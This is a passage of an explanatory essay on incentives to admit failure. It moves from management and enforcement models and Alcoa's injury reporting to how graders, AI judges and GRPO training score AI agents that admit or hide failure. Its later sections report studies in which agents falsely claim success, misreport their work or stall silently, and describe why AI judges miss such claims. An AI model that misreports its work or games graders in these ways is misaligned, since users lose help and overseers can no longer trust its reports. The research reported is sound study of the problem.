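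People can be slow to change their minds even when they have the evidence. In *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments*, participants chose between options while one of them gradually became better or worse. Those who saw only the results of their own choices picked the better option 44 per cent of the time after an improvement and 67 per cent after a decline. For those who also saw what the other option would have paid, the figures were 52 and 64 per cent. The fuller information roughly halved the gap, from 23 percentage points to 12. Even if the director reacts well every week in front of everyone, some managers will probably take a while to respond.

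A public punishment may, however, do less damage than the example implies. *Optimistic biases in observational learning of value* found that people who learned by watching others overrated the poor options, as if the bad outcomes were less likely to happen to them. Marek might therefore give Ines's punishment less weight than she does. But the study used laboratory choices with money at stake, and the woman in financial services did not expect her boss to treat her any better than he had treated others.

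Later punishment can also undo a good first reaction. In the table, two later punishments silence Marek again. The director could do the same damage with Ines's case alone, by thanking her in July and taking her project away in September. Marek would then count her admission as punished, and his estimate would rise from 0.60 to 0.80.

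## Does making failure safe to report make failure more common?

A director who never punishes an admission gives managers like Marek a reason to speak up, but may also give them less reason to keep their projects out of trouble. In May, before the first trial transfer, Ines could have checked the old customer records by hand. The work is tedious, and she counts it as 0.5 units of harm to herself. Suppose it would have cut the chance of failure from 50 to 30 per cent. If a failure does her 4 units of harm, checking reduces her expected harm from failure by 0.8 units, so she does it. If she can fail, admit it and suffer nothing, she gains nothing by checking and skips it. The director may then get an honest red report in July about a failure that checking could have prevented.

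The objection is stronger when leaders respond to bad news by sending help. An engineer lent to Ines in July may do the work she avoided in May, while a colleague who did check his records gets no engineer. After a few years of this, the director may no longer know which managers are good, because everyone who fails reports it promptly and faces no consequences. Most people would still take some care out of pride, but a company replacing its billing software would probably want more protection against failure.

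### What an employer gives up for an early warning

*Is no news bad news?* (Levitt and Snyder, 1997) presents a mathematical model of an employer who wants both hard work and early warning. The employer hires a manager to run a project but cannot see how hard the manager works. Partway through, the manager privately learns the project's chance of success, which tends to be higher after hard work. The manager then reports that chance, truthfully or not, and the employer can cancel the project or let it run. Pay cannot fall below a fixed floor, so the employer has to motivate the manager with bonuses.

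In the best contract that includes warnings, the manager earns the most if the project succeeds, less if the employer cancels it because of the manager's warning, and the least if it fails without warning.

The employer does not have to pay extra for honesty as long as the warning does not lead to any action that affects the project. Suppose Ines's director responds to her doubts by extending the licence for the old billing software as a backup. The director will still find out in October whether the new software works and can base Ines's bonus on that alone, so Ines gains nothing by lying.

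Cancelling the project is different because nobody then finds out how it would have ended. An idle manager and an unlucky one both collect the bonus for a warning, so hard work pays less than it did. To restore the incentive, the employer has to pay more for success. Let *k* be what hard work costs the manager, and let *z* be the chance of success below which the employer cancels. Let *A* be the average of *x* or *z*, whichever is larger, when the manager works hard, and *B* the same average when the manager does not. Levitt and Snyder's formulas are then

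bonus for success = *k* ÷ (*A* − *B*)

bonus for a warning = *z* × bonus for success.

In an invented example, hard work costs the manager 1 unit, success earns the company 100 and failure loses it 100. If the manager is idle, the project's chance of success is drawn at random from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Hard work in effect gives the manager two such draws and lets him or her keep the higher one.

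| When the employer cancels | Bonus for success | Bonus for a warning | Average bonus paid | Company's average gain after bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 6 | None | 4 | 29.3 |
| If the chance of success is below 50% | 12 | 6 | 8.5 | 33.2 |
| If the chance of success is below 40% | 9.3 | 3.7 | 6.4 | 34.4 |

Projects with less than an even chance of success lose money on average, but the company does better if it lets some of them run. Those with a 40 to 50 per cent chance lose the company 0.9 units on average, but tolerating them saves it 2.1 units in bonuses. To get early warning, the company therefore pays higher bonuses and accepts a few losing projects. It may also have to accept less effort from the manager. If success and failure were worth only 30 units instead of 100, the company would do best to pay no bonuses and accept an idle manager who reports honestly.

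The employer also has to keep its promise to let some doubtful projects continue, which is hard once a manager has said that a project will probably lose money. Levitt and Snyder show that an employer that cannot make that promise credibly may do better not to ask for warnings. They suggest leaving the decision to the manager, moving the team off site, or being too busy to interfere.

They expect the same trade-off when a superior responds less drastically, for instance by adding resources. That would apply to the help Mulally arranged for Fields. But in their model the outcome is the only evidence of how hard the manager worked. An engineer who joined Ines's team would learn within a day or two whether anybody had checked the records, so help can reveal carelessness as well as hide it.

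### A price for admitting failure

Law enforcement theory offers a way to encourage people to admit failure while keeping most of the penalty for it. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, considered people who can report their own harmful acts, such as breaches of environmental or safety rules. Suppose the authority finds a concealed failure with probability *q* and punishes it with a penalty *S*. The expected penalty for concealment is then *q* × *S*. If the penalty for people who report themselves is slightly below *q* × *S*, they are better off reporting, and the expected penalty for failing is almost as high as before.

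For Ines, let *q* be 0.4 and *S* be 10. Her average penalty for hiding a failure is then 4, so the director sets the penalty for admitting it at 3.9, and she admits it because this is 0.1 lower. In May, checking the records would reduce her expected penalty by a fifth of 3.9, or 0.78, compared with 0.8 before. This still outweighs the burden of checking, which is 0.5, so she checks. The director has weakened the deterrent by 2.5 per cent and now hears about the failure in July.

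Kaplow and Shavell identify two further advantages. The authority saves money because it does not have to detect people who come forward, and those people face a sure penalty instead of an uncertain one. Someone who dislikes risk might even accept a sure penalty slightly above 4. The rule should work less well on people who enjoy risk, and Keil and colleagues' review found that such people are more likely to misreport projects anyway.

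Everything depends on the chance of discovery, however.

| Chance of discovery, *q* | Average penalty for hiding | Penalty for admitting | What checking the records saves Ines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4 | 3.9 | 0.78 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.1 (a payment) | −0.02 |

When *q* is one in ten, Ines no longer checks. Even without the lenient treatment of admissions, checking would have saved her only 0.2, so the leniency is not the cause. When *q* is zero, the size of the penalty *S* makes no difference, because it is multiplied by zero. Only a payment can then make admission worthwhile, and that payment turns failure into a small source of income.

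A bonus for success makes this much worse, because people who hide a failure also collect the bonus unless they are caught. Suppose the bonus is 5. With *q* at 0.4, a hidden failure brings in 5 six times out of ten and costs 10 the other four, an average loss of 1. A penalty of 0.9 for admitting failure is low enough to make admission the better choice, and success still leaves Ines 5.9 units better off than an admitted failure. With *q* at zero, a hidden failure always brings in 5. The director would have to pay more than 5 for an admission, and Ines would then do better to fail than to succeed. (Developers who reward honesty in AI agents separately from success can run into the same difficulty.) Changing the payments cannot solve this, so the director has to find a way to discover at least some hidden failures. Levitt and Snyder's employer avoids the problem because everyone eventually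 sees how an uncancelled project turned out.

In practice the director would also need a margin wider than 0.1, because people act on their own guess about *q*, the chance of discovery. If Ines guesses 0.3, she expects to lose only 3 by hiding the trouble, so she sends yellow. Lowering the penalty for admission to 2 would persuade anyone whose guess is above 0.2 to admit the trouble. But the checking would then save Ines only 0.4, so she would skip it.

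Punishing concealment can also discourage late admissions. Once Ines has sent one false yellow, a red mark in August reveals that she concealed the trouble in July. If the director penalizes her the full 10 for that, she is better off continuing to hide it and losing 4 on average. The rule therefore has to leave some reward for a late admission, though a smaller one than for a prompt admission. Denmark's 72-hour limit encourages controllers to report quickly, but it does less to encourage someone who decides to report on the fourth day.

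Denmark removed the penalty for properly reported mistakes, but controllers still have a reason to avoid them because they don't want aircraft to collide. The law also doesn't protect gross negligence, so the policy is less generous than this reasoning suggests. Levitt and Snyder similarly point out that airline pilots need no special incentive to report a faulty aircraft because they will be on board. The objection is strongest where the person responsible for a failure suffers little from it, as Ines might if she could move to another job before October.

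### Tolerating failure for a while

Experiments can test whether people try less hard when failure carries no penalty. For *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, Ederer and Manso (2013) recruited 379 people to a laboratory at Harvard Business School, and most of them ran a computerised lemonade stand. In each of 20 rounds, they chose a location, price, colour and the amounts of sugar and lemon. In a letter, the previous manager recommended a decent recipe for the business district and said he had never tried selling anywhere else. The school was the most profitable location, but the business district recipe did badly there, so anyone who moved was likely to lose money at first.

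The researchers randomly varied how participants were paid. One group of 51 received a fixed wage, and 46 received half of their profits from all 20 rounds. Another 47 received half of their profits from the last ten rounds only, so early failure did not reduce their pay. Two more groups had the same contract as this third group, except that the experiment would end after ten rounds if they had earned too little. If that happened, one group, of 78 people, would get a small payoff, and the other, of 71, would get nothing.

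| Pay | Rounds spent away from the business district in the first half | Finished at the school |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 60% | 60% |
| Half of all profits | 51% | 40% |
| Half of profits from the second half | 82% | 80% |
| The same, with a threat of dismissal | 47% | 45% |
| The same, with the threat and a payoff | 59% | 65% |

The fixed-wage group's results give the objection some support. People on a fixed wage spent about 24 seconds on each decision, while those paid for some or all of their profits spent 30 or 31. Only 55 per cent of the fixed-wage group kept careful notes, compared with 82 per cent of those paid for their profits in the second half. But the second-half group spent longer on decisions than the fixed-wage group even in the first ten rounds, when their profits earned them nothing. They knew that later results would count and that what they learned would help.

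Comparing the two groups under threat comes closest to testing whether safe failure makes failure more common. In the group with the payoff, 27 per cent earned too little in the first half and had to stop, compared with 18 per cent in the group without it. The difference could easily be due to chance, but one would expect some increase if the payoff encouraged people to try the school. Among those who reached the end, more of the group with the payoff had found the best location. The payoff's advantage was too small to be statistically significant when everybody's choice after ten rounds was counted, including the choices of those who then had to stop.

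Tolerating early failure worked here because people learned things from bad rounds that they could not have learned by being careful. Ines would learn little by losing customer accounts that a week of checking could have saved. Ederer and Manso also cite evidence that ordinary pay for performance raises output in routine work such as fitting windscreens. A director might therefore forgive a failed trial of an untested method more readily than a failure to check the records, and still hold Ines to the October launch.

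The experiment also cannot show how tolerance affects honesty, because the computer recorded every profit, so nobody could hide a bad round. Huang (2025), in *Replication of “Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?”*, registered a repeat of the experiment with at least 379 people in China and 144 in the United States. The repeat was still under way in March 2026.

### Expensive concealment at Alcoa

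Many institutions already punish an admitted offence less severely than a discovered one. Levitt and Snyder give honour codes and guilty pleas as examples. The aluminium company Alcoa did something similar with injuries under Paul O'Neill, who became chief executive in 1987. William O'Rourke, who later headed safety there, described the system in Carnegie Council's *The Power of Safety* (2012). Whenever an injury anywhere in the world kept someone off work the next day, O'Neill wanted to know within 24 hours who was hurt, why, and what the plant had done about it.

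O'Neill had the heads of Alcoa's business units call him personally about these injuries. According to ISHN's *Treasury chief gets blunt about safety*, he wanted them to ask themselves, "Why do I have to make this call I hate to make?" The call was an unpleasant and certain penalty for admitting an injury, equivalent to Ines's 3.9. It gave the heads a reason to prevent injuries but was much milder than losing their jobs.

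O'Rourke tells of an Alcoa executive who did lose his job. Carbon monoxide overcame about 170 people at an Alcoa plant in Mexico, and the president of the business unit covered it up. A Benedictine nun then told O'Neill at an annual meeting that Alcoa was hurting people in Mexico. O'Neill denied it because he thought he would have heard within 24 hours. But he sent a team to investigate. When the team confirmed her story, he publicly dismissed the president, a friend who ran the most profitable business in the company.

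This account is a recollection from years later, and some details are unsettled. O'Rourke describes the public announcement first as an article in The Wall Street Journal and then as a letter. The president maintained that he had reported the incident, but O'Rourke objected that the report made it sound as if the plant had held an open house and some ambulances had turned up. If so, the president had done something like reporting a project as yellow when it was red. O'Neill also may not have dismissed him only for concealment, since 170 people had been poisoned and a nun had embarrassed O'Neill in front of his shareholders.

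A later case separates the two better. The general manager of an Alcoa plant in Australia, whom the company had recruited as a future leader, told his safety manager not to report every incident. The safety manager called the company's anonymous compliance line. Alcoa sent its best record keeper from Tennessee, who found 52 unreported incidents, 48 of them minor. The general manager lost his job for hiding the incidents, though he probably would have kept it if he had reported them. O'Rourke says he advised the man's superiors that 60,000 employees were watching what they did.

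According to O'Rourke, the Australian manager hid the incidents because he had learned in his training how much safety mattered at Alcoa. A company that takes failure very seriously gives people a reason to hide it as well as to avoid it. Alcoa needed the compliance line and auditors who checked the injury records to make concealment risky. In Mexico those safeguards had apparently not been enough, and O'Neill heard the truth from an outsider.

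His first answer to the nun shows how easily a superior can mistake silence for good news. In the laboratory experiments of *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, people with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and tended to withhold it when it was not. Recipients were too trusting of silence unless they repeatedly found out what it had concealed. Hiding trouble is more rewarding when superiors are this trusting, so a director who occasionally checks a project reported as green also makes admitting trouble more attractive.

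Alcoa's reported injury rate fell steeply after 1987, when about two in every hundred workers had an injury that kept them off work. Some of the fall could have been due to concealment. But the Carnegie Council also quotes O'Rourke as saying that the average absence after such an injury fell from nearly five days to less than two. If managers had mainly been hiding minor injuries, the serious ones would have remained in the figures and the average absence should have risen. Managers could still have shortened absences by bringing injured people back too early, so this is only modest support for O'Neill's system.

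### Work after the red mark

Mulally expected progress by the next Thursday, so a red mark brought Fields more work instead of a penalty. This kept up effort in a different way from Alcoa's telephone call. But a weekly follow-up does little to prevent carelessness before the trouble starts. It would make Ines work hard on the repair in July but give her little reason to check the records in May. The director could ask every project manager in the spring whether they had made such checks, and look at the evidence. Managers who skipped them would then face consequences even if their projects stayed green, and admitting trouble later would not add to the penalty. Levitt and Snyder regard this kind of monitoring as a substitute for paying for early warnings. A bank teller's work is easy to monitor, but research and development is much harder, because even an expert may be unable to tell laziness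 from bad luck.

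## How do graders score an AI agent that admits it failed?

An AI agent's tool calls leave a record, so a grader could monitor the agent far more closely than any director could monitor Ines. Many graders don't use that record. The simplest is a test that checks the final result and gives 1 for success and 0 for failure.

Suppose Ines's company uses an AI agent to answer customers, and a customer who has paid a bill twice asks for the extra £40 back. The refund tool returns an error. The agent can admit it couldn't make the refund and pass the customer to a colleague, or it can say the money is on its way. The test checks the company's accounts for a £40 refund, finds none, and scores the agent 0 in both cases.

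In this case, the failure is certain to be discovered, but the agent's score is the same whether it admits the failure or conceals it, so the agent gains nothing by admitting it. The customer will ring somebody else today if the agent admits the failure, or wait a fortnight for money that isn't coming if it doesn't. A neutral score also doesn't guarantee that an agent will keep admitting failures, since *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) describes failure disclosure as unstable under reinforcement learning.

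The same test puts an agent at a disadvantage if it stops before trying. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) considers an agent that lacks a piece of information it needs, such as an account number. Asking for it uses up turns and may leave the task unfinished, whereas a guess may be right. A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right scores 0.1 on average and stopping scores 0, even if a wrong guess would send the £40 to a stranger. The paper cites an observation that graders for web agents give zero both to an agent that holds back and to one that leaks the user's credit card.

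A test can even fail an agent for following instructions. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 74 web tasks, first in their original wording and then in the words of various simulated users. In 11.2 per cent of the runs that lost points after the rewording, the test failed the agent for stopping before the last step, which the agent did because the user wanted to review a draft or finish the job personally.

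### When an AI model reads the agent's account

For many tasks, nobody can write a reliable test, so developers have an AI model read a transcript of the run and judge it. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined how such judges treat failed runs, using tasks whose results a program had already checked.

The first set of runs came from tau2-bench, a collection of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. Agents built on eight families of models produced 9,876 runs, of which 1,730 failed. Advani sorted the failures by the wording of the agent's last message. Phrases such as "successfully" or "has been processed" marked a false success, and phrases such as "I cannot" or an offer to transfer the customer to a human marked an honest failure. Messages with both kinds of phrase, or neither, went into a third group. A human reader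 checked a sample of 200 labels and agreed with 91.5 per cent of them. The honest group was loosely defined, because it could include an agent that handed the customer over or asked "shall I proceed?" without saying that anything had gone wrong.

The second set, 1,879 failed runs from a benchmark called AppWorld, avoids this problem. In AppWorld, coding agents operate simulated apps for email, shopping and payments, and enter "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish. Advani left out runs that ended without an entry, as well as two agent designs that entered "success" every time they finished.

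| Task | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Shop | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| Apps (AppWorld) | 1,879 | 76% | 24% | None |

Five judge models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini) then evaluated about 300 of the customer-service runs, split roughly evenly between real successes, false successes and honest failures. Each judge gave a verdict on whether the agent had completed the task, along with its confidence in that verdict. Advani converted these into a failure score from 0 (certainly completed) to 1 (certainly failed).

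One can test how well the judges' failure scores separate false successes from real ones by repeatedly drawing a run from each group at random and checking how often the false success scores higher. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. No judge got above 0.65. Advani tried five kinds of prompt, including a checklist and a turn-by-turn review, and also a warning that agents sometimes claim completion without having acted. Giving some of the judges the full task specification, with the actions the agent should have taken, did not help either. A simple program trained on word frequencies reached about 0.83 on tasks that were not in its training data, so the transcripts did contain usable clues.

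The judges scored from 0.18 to 0.30 when false successes were paired with honest failures, which means each judge considered the honest run the likelier failure in at least seven pairs out of ten. Neither run had completed its task, so a perfect judge would have given both the maximum failure score, producing a tie, or 0.5. Advani had asked only whether the agent completed the task, so "no" was the right answer for the honest failures. The judges erred by accepting the false successes, not by marking agents down for honesty.

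An agent trained on these scores would still receive a lower reward for being honest. For three of the judges, Advani compared runs that used the language of success with runs that used the language of failure, and found that the honest runs received failure scores 0.27 to 0.36 higher. If a developer used the judge's confidence in completion as the reward, admitting a failure would lower an agent's reward by about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

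Catching some of the false claims may not remove this disadvantage. Let *h* be the reward for an admitted failure, *b* the reward for a false success that the judge accepts, *d* the reward for one that it catches, and *q* the chance of catching it. Admission earns more when

*h* > (1 − *q*) × *b* + *q* × *d*.

Suppose *h* is 0.3 and *b* is 0.6. If the judge treats a false success it catches as an ordinary failure, *d* is also 0.3, and a false claim scores higher on average than an admission unless the judge catches every one. Ines's director had the same problem, because the penalty did not depend on whether she had confessed. If a caught claim scores 0 instead, admitting failure scores higher on average once the judge catches more than half of false claims.

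### Is it the wording?

Advani attributes the judges' mistakes in customer service to confident closing messages. To test this, Advani had GPT-4o rewrite the last message of 50 honest failures to claim success, leaving the rest of each run unchanged. Of the 45 that had originally contained an explicit admission of failure, the judges GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each gave 11, about a quarter, a better verdict after the rewrite.

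The wording of the last message cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the range of 0.18 to 0.30 includes prompts from which Advani had removed that message, and others from which he had removed everything the agent wrote to the customer. False successes may look more like finished work throughout, perhaps because an agent that admits failure tends to stop earlier. If so, an honest agent would lose points partly for the work it left undone, and a judge that ignored tone would still score it lower than an agent that falsely claimed success.

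The app tasks give similar but less clear evidence. Three of the judges saw only a list of the agent's actions, with no closing message, and scored between 0.27 and 0.54. Every run in this comparison had failed, so a perfect judge would again have scored 0.5. Only the results well below that, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5's 0.27, show a judge favouring false successes, though Advani counts the whole range as another failure of the judges. Advani thinks the judges took longer and more complex sequences of actions as a sign of completion.

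All five judges were also older models by the time the study appeared, and newer ones can do much better when asked about the report itself. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) used GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a coding agent's report with the record of its work. On 419 reports from real projects, this method scored 93 out of 100 on a measure that gives faithful and unfaithful reports equal weight. The same model scored about 13 points lower when it was only asked to find unfaithful claims. The two studies differ in model, task and question, so it is unclear how much each difference contributed to the better result.

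### The customer who could check

The 3 per cent in the telecom row is the most encouraging number in Advani's study. In the airline and shop tasks only the agent could change anything in the system, but in the telecom tasks the simulated customer could act too and could check the outcome independently. A customer whose phone still has no signal can say so before the agent closes the conversation. A Danish controller is in a similar position to the agent, having to assume that the pilot will report a near miss.

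Advani presents this as a hypothesis. Only one set of tasks was of this kind, with 15 false successes, and it differed from the others in more than what the customer could do. For instance, telecom faults may be well suited to a hand-off, which counted as an honest failure. The evidence also concerns how agents behave when somebody can check their work, not how a grader scores them afterwards.

### How often graders meet a false report

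A grader's tendency to credit false claims of success matters because agents' reports are often misleading. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, twelve models produced 774 incomplete reviews on OverclaimBench, a set of file-review tasks. The agent admitted that it had left files unread in only 19.6 per cent of these reviews. It did not mention the gap in 27.5 per cent, and it claimed to have read everything in 52.8 per cent.

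The researchers had also planted defects in the files. The kind of review affected the share that agents found, but not in the desired way.

| What the agent did | Runs | Planted defects found |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 68% |
| Left files unread and did not mention it | 213 | 58% |
| Left files unread and claimed a full review | 409 | 42% |
| Left files unread and admitted it | 152 | 23% |

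A grader that counted defects and ignored the report would have given the honest reviews the lowest score. This is partly because admissions were more common in a task about checking mathematical proofs, where defects were harder to find. But honesty and poor results will often go together, since agents have more to admit when the work has gone badly. Training on results alone could therefore penalize honest reports even if the grader didn't score honesty.

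In *K-Bench*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) used real requests instead of designed tasks. They gave nine models the opening messages of 178 sessions on a commercial research platform, and three AI judges scored the 1,602 runs after opening the files the agents produced. Overclaiming was the most common of 16 kinds of failure, and judges marked it in 31.4 per cent of their assessments. At least one judge saw it in 54.4 per cent of the runs, but all three agreed on it in only 12.9 per cent. The rate for individual models ranged from 6.4 to 68.2 per cent and did not closely follow the quality of their work. No human scored any of the runs. The company that runs the platform employs all the researchers, although it did not make any of the nine models.

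Agents also misreport their work in everyday programming. Yang and colleagues found at least one unfaithful claim in 37 per cent of 435 work reports. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, examined 20,574 coding sessions for moments when a developer objected to something the agent had done. The agent had misreported its own work in 22.58 per cent of these episodes, and that share grew over time while the overall rate of episodes fell. The count excludes misreports that developers never noticed.

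### Human raters and their substitutes

People also grade AI models, usually by choosing the better of two answers. Leslie John's experiments on bearers of bad news give some reason to expect that graders would mark down an agent that admits failure. There is little direct evidence, and most of the relevant studies are about doubt expressed in a written answer, which is milder than admitting that a task has failed.

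*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) tested whether an assertive tone influences people who are checking answers for errors. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* cites the 2023 paper's finding that assertive answers can seem more factual without being so. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that, in the choices it analysed, raters marked down expressions of uncertainty but did not favour certainty. Emphatic wording was slightly more common in the answers they rejected (2.95 per cent) than in those they preferred (2.72 per cent).

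Developers often use such choices to train a reward model, an AI model that predicts which answers people will prefer and scores new answers in their place. The reward model in *Relying on the Unreliable* scored plain statements highest, with an average of 4.03, followed by emphatic ones at 0.82 and hedged ones at −1.86.

The bias has persisted in newer reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of these models on pairs of answers with the same content, one of which began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". When the answer was wrong, all five models scored the direct version higher, although the hedged one deserved the higher score because it was less misleading. Hedging a correct answer also made the models less likely to rank it above a wrong one, lowering their accuracy by 22.6 per cent on average.

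Fein and colleagues corrected much of this without retraining the models. They identified a pattern in each model's internal activity that separated hedged answers from direct ones, and removed it. The models then scored direct answers higher on questions where they had ranked the answers correctly, and hedged answers higher where they had not. Admitting failure differs from hedging, though, because an agent that says "I think the refund went through" is still offering a result. A reward model might give a lower or higher score to an agent that says the refund failed.

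Li and colleagues come closest to comparing an admitted failure with a concealed one, although they used an AI model to play every user and rate the agent's work from 1 to 5. Of 800 failed runs on tasks such as sending an email or booking a stay, the simulated users considered 56 per cent done when the agent delivered its report, but only 27 per cent after they saw what had actually changed on the website.

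Some of these users had good reason to be satisfied, because they had asked the agent to stop early. Li and colleagues excluded those cases and looked at 205 other runs that had lost points. When the agent misreported the outcome, users gave an average rating of 3.47 and considered 55 per cent of the tasks done, compared with 3.13 and 41 per cent when it did not. The gap is modest, and the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways. Li and colleagues also warn that simulated ratings cannot replace those of real people. But a person who saw only the agent's report would have little else to judge by, and would probably make some of the same mistakes.

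According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, OpenAI attributed its o3 model's false claims about what it had done to graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful.

### Credit for an honest failure

Some graders score an honest failure above a confident one. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reproduces instructions for an AI rater to score honesty on a five-point scale. A confident answer that is entirely wrong gets 1, and a wrong answer given with doubt gets 2. "I don't know" gets 3, the same as a mostly correct answer with minor errors.

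Generous credit for admitting failure changes when an attempt is worth making. Suppose a grader gives 1 for success, 0.3 for stopping with an honest explanation and 0 for a wrong result. An agent with a 25% chance of guessing the right account number will score higher on average if it stops, which is what the company wants. But the same is true of an agent with a 25% chance of repairing a billing program, where a failed attempt might do no harm. The right amount of credit therefore depends on how much damage a wrong attempt would do.

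A grader can also require the agent to explain itself. *AgentAbstain* (2026) includes tasks on which the agent ought not to act. It passes agents that refuse openly, ask for clarification or point out the problem, and fails those that avoid the harmful action silently, because silence "gives the user nothing to act on". Agents stalled silently in 17.8 per cent of these runs. Giving half credit for stalling barely changed the ranking of the 17 models, but full credit changed it considerably and raised the score of Kimi K2.5, which often stalled, by 24.1 percentage points. These agents were right not to act, though, so the benchmark rewards a correct decision and its explanation more than the admission of a failure.

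*Partial Evidence Bench* (2026) is closer to Ines's case, because some of its tasks are impossible to complete with the documents the agent is allowed to see. It separately scores how well the agent reports what is missing, and a vague hedge is not enough. Other tasks have complete evidence, so an agent can't do well by calling everything incomplete.

The judges in *K-Bench* also scored honesty separately, giving full marks for stating failures plainly. Each run's overall score was weighted by what mattered most for the request, and honesty did not necessarily raise it much. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra averaged 6.29 for honesty but scored 2.78 overall, while Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash averaged 5.41 for honesty and scored 5.84 overall. Nemotron's low overall score is understandable, because it ran out of room before finishing almost two-thirds of its tasks. The judges also agreed less about how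 to rank runs on honesty than on any other quality, so the honesty score would be a noisy reward.

Graders can also check the agent's claim against the result. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) independently regrades the work and compares the outcome with what the agent said, to tell false claims from grading errors. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) scores a task by whether the agent met the user's goal, and separately counts false statements, such as reporting an order that the agent never placed. An agent that admits it could not place the order would fail the task but would not be counted as making a false statement. Both methods need an independent way to find out what happened, and developers often use AI judges because they don't have one.

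## What does training do to an agent's admissions once they are scored?

Many developers train agents with GRPO, a method in which the model attempts the same task several times, often eight. The training program compares each attempt's reward with the group's average, then makes the behaviour in above-average attempts slightly more likely and the behaviour in below-average ones slightly less likely.

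Suppose an agent has failed at a task and either admits it, with probability *p*, or claims success. (In Ines's calculation, *p* was the chance of discovery.) Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, derive the average effect of one group on a choice like this. Leaving out constants, it is

push on admission = *p* × (1 − *p*) × (reward for admitting − average reward for claiming success).

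The push changes the log-odds of admission, ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), which are 0 when the agent admits half of its failures and −4.6 when it admits one in a hundred. The direction of the push depends on the difference in reward. Its size includes the factor *p* × (1 − *p*) because training can compare the rewards for the two kinds of report only when a group contains both.

If a grader gives 0 for an admission and 1 for a claim of success that it accepts, and it accepts 30 per cent of false claims, then a false claim scores 0.3 more than an admission on average. This is about the same gap as with Advani's AI judges. When *p* is 0.5, the push is 0.25 × −0.3, or −0.075. If each update changes the log-odds by exactly the push, the agent goes from admitting half of its failures to admitting a tenth in about 44 updates. Falling from a tenth to a hundredth takes about 315 more, because the push weakens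 as admissions become rarer.

### When admissions become rare

Now suppose the developer corrects the grader so that it catches every false claim and gives 0.3 for an admission. An admission now earns 0.3 more than a false claim, but the grader can only reward admissions that the agent makes.

| Chance of admitting, *p* | Push under the faulty grader | Push under the corrected grader | Chance that eight failed attempts include an admission |
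|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.075 | +0.075 | 99.6% |
| 0.1 | −0.027 | +0.027 | 57% |
| 0.01 | −0.003 | +0.003 | 8% |
| 0.001 | −0.0003 | +0.0003 | 0.8% |

At *p* = 0.01, about 92 per cent of groups consist of eight false claims that all score 0, and the agent learns nothing from them. It learns only from the few groups that contain an admission, and on average it recovers as slowly as it declined.

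Raising the reward for each admission may not help. The standard form of GRPO takes the difference between each attempt's reward and the group's average, then divides it by the group's standard deviation. If one attempt in eight is an admission and the other seven earn 0, the admission's adjusted score is √7, or about 2.6, whether its reward was 0.3 or 30. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for models that rarely answer. Some versions of GRPO skip the division, but even then, *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that simply adding a moderate reward for a safe alternative to guessing gives brittle results.

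A behaviour can also become too rare to recover. According to *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026), a response whose probability is far below one in *K* almost never appears in *K* attempts, so it gets no reward. Its probability can then only fall as other responses become more likely. This resembles the hot stove effect. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) reports a milder form of this problem in real training, where GRPO almost never raised the probability of the rarest correct answers.

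*Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model had to find a passcode of three colours. When the passcode was green-blue-red, the model succeeded in 60 per cent of its first attempts and reached 100 per cent within eight updates. When the passcode was red-red-green, groups of 256 attempts contained no success, and the success rate stayed at zero.

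### Twenty retrainings of the same model

If an admission and a false claim both earn 0, the formula does not favour either one. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Steven Feng and colleagues at Stanford and Anthropic studied what happens to admissions under such a reward. They used an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown, in which the model must combine four numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. They first taught Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model with 1.5 billion parameters, to admit failure by training it on 865 correct solutions and 135 failed searches that ended in a truthful report. It then admitted 67.7 per cent of its failures on a fixed set of hard puzzles.

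From this starting point they ran 300 steps of GRPO, sampling 32 answers in each and rewarding correct answers but not admissions. They did this 20 times, changing only the random seed, which determines the order of the puzzles and the sampling of answers. The 20 models solved between 34.0 and 49.0 per cent of the test attempts. Their disclosure rates, the share of failed attempts in which they admitted failure, ranged from 25.7 to 90.3 per cent. A developer who looked only at the solve rates would have missed how widely the models differed in admitting failure.

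The average disclosure rate fell only slightly, from 0.677 to 0.628, with ten models ending above the starting rate and ten below it. This is roughly what we would expect if the reward had little effect on average and the differences between models were mostly chance. In each run, between 9 and 28 per cent of the failed answers included a claim of success. One model, given a target of 10, said it had verified its answer and then gave an expression that equals 15.

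Feng and colleagues also found large differences with other models and with another task, in which the model has to find the shortest route through a grid.

| Model and task | Runs | Disclosure rate | Solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 20 | 0.257–0.903 | 0.340–0.490 |
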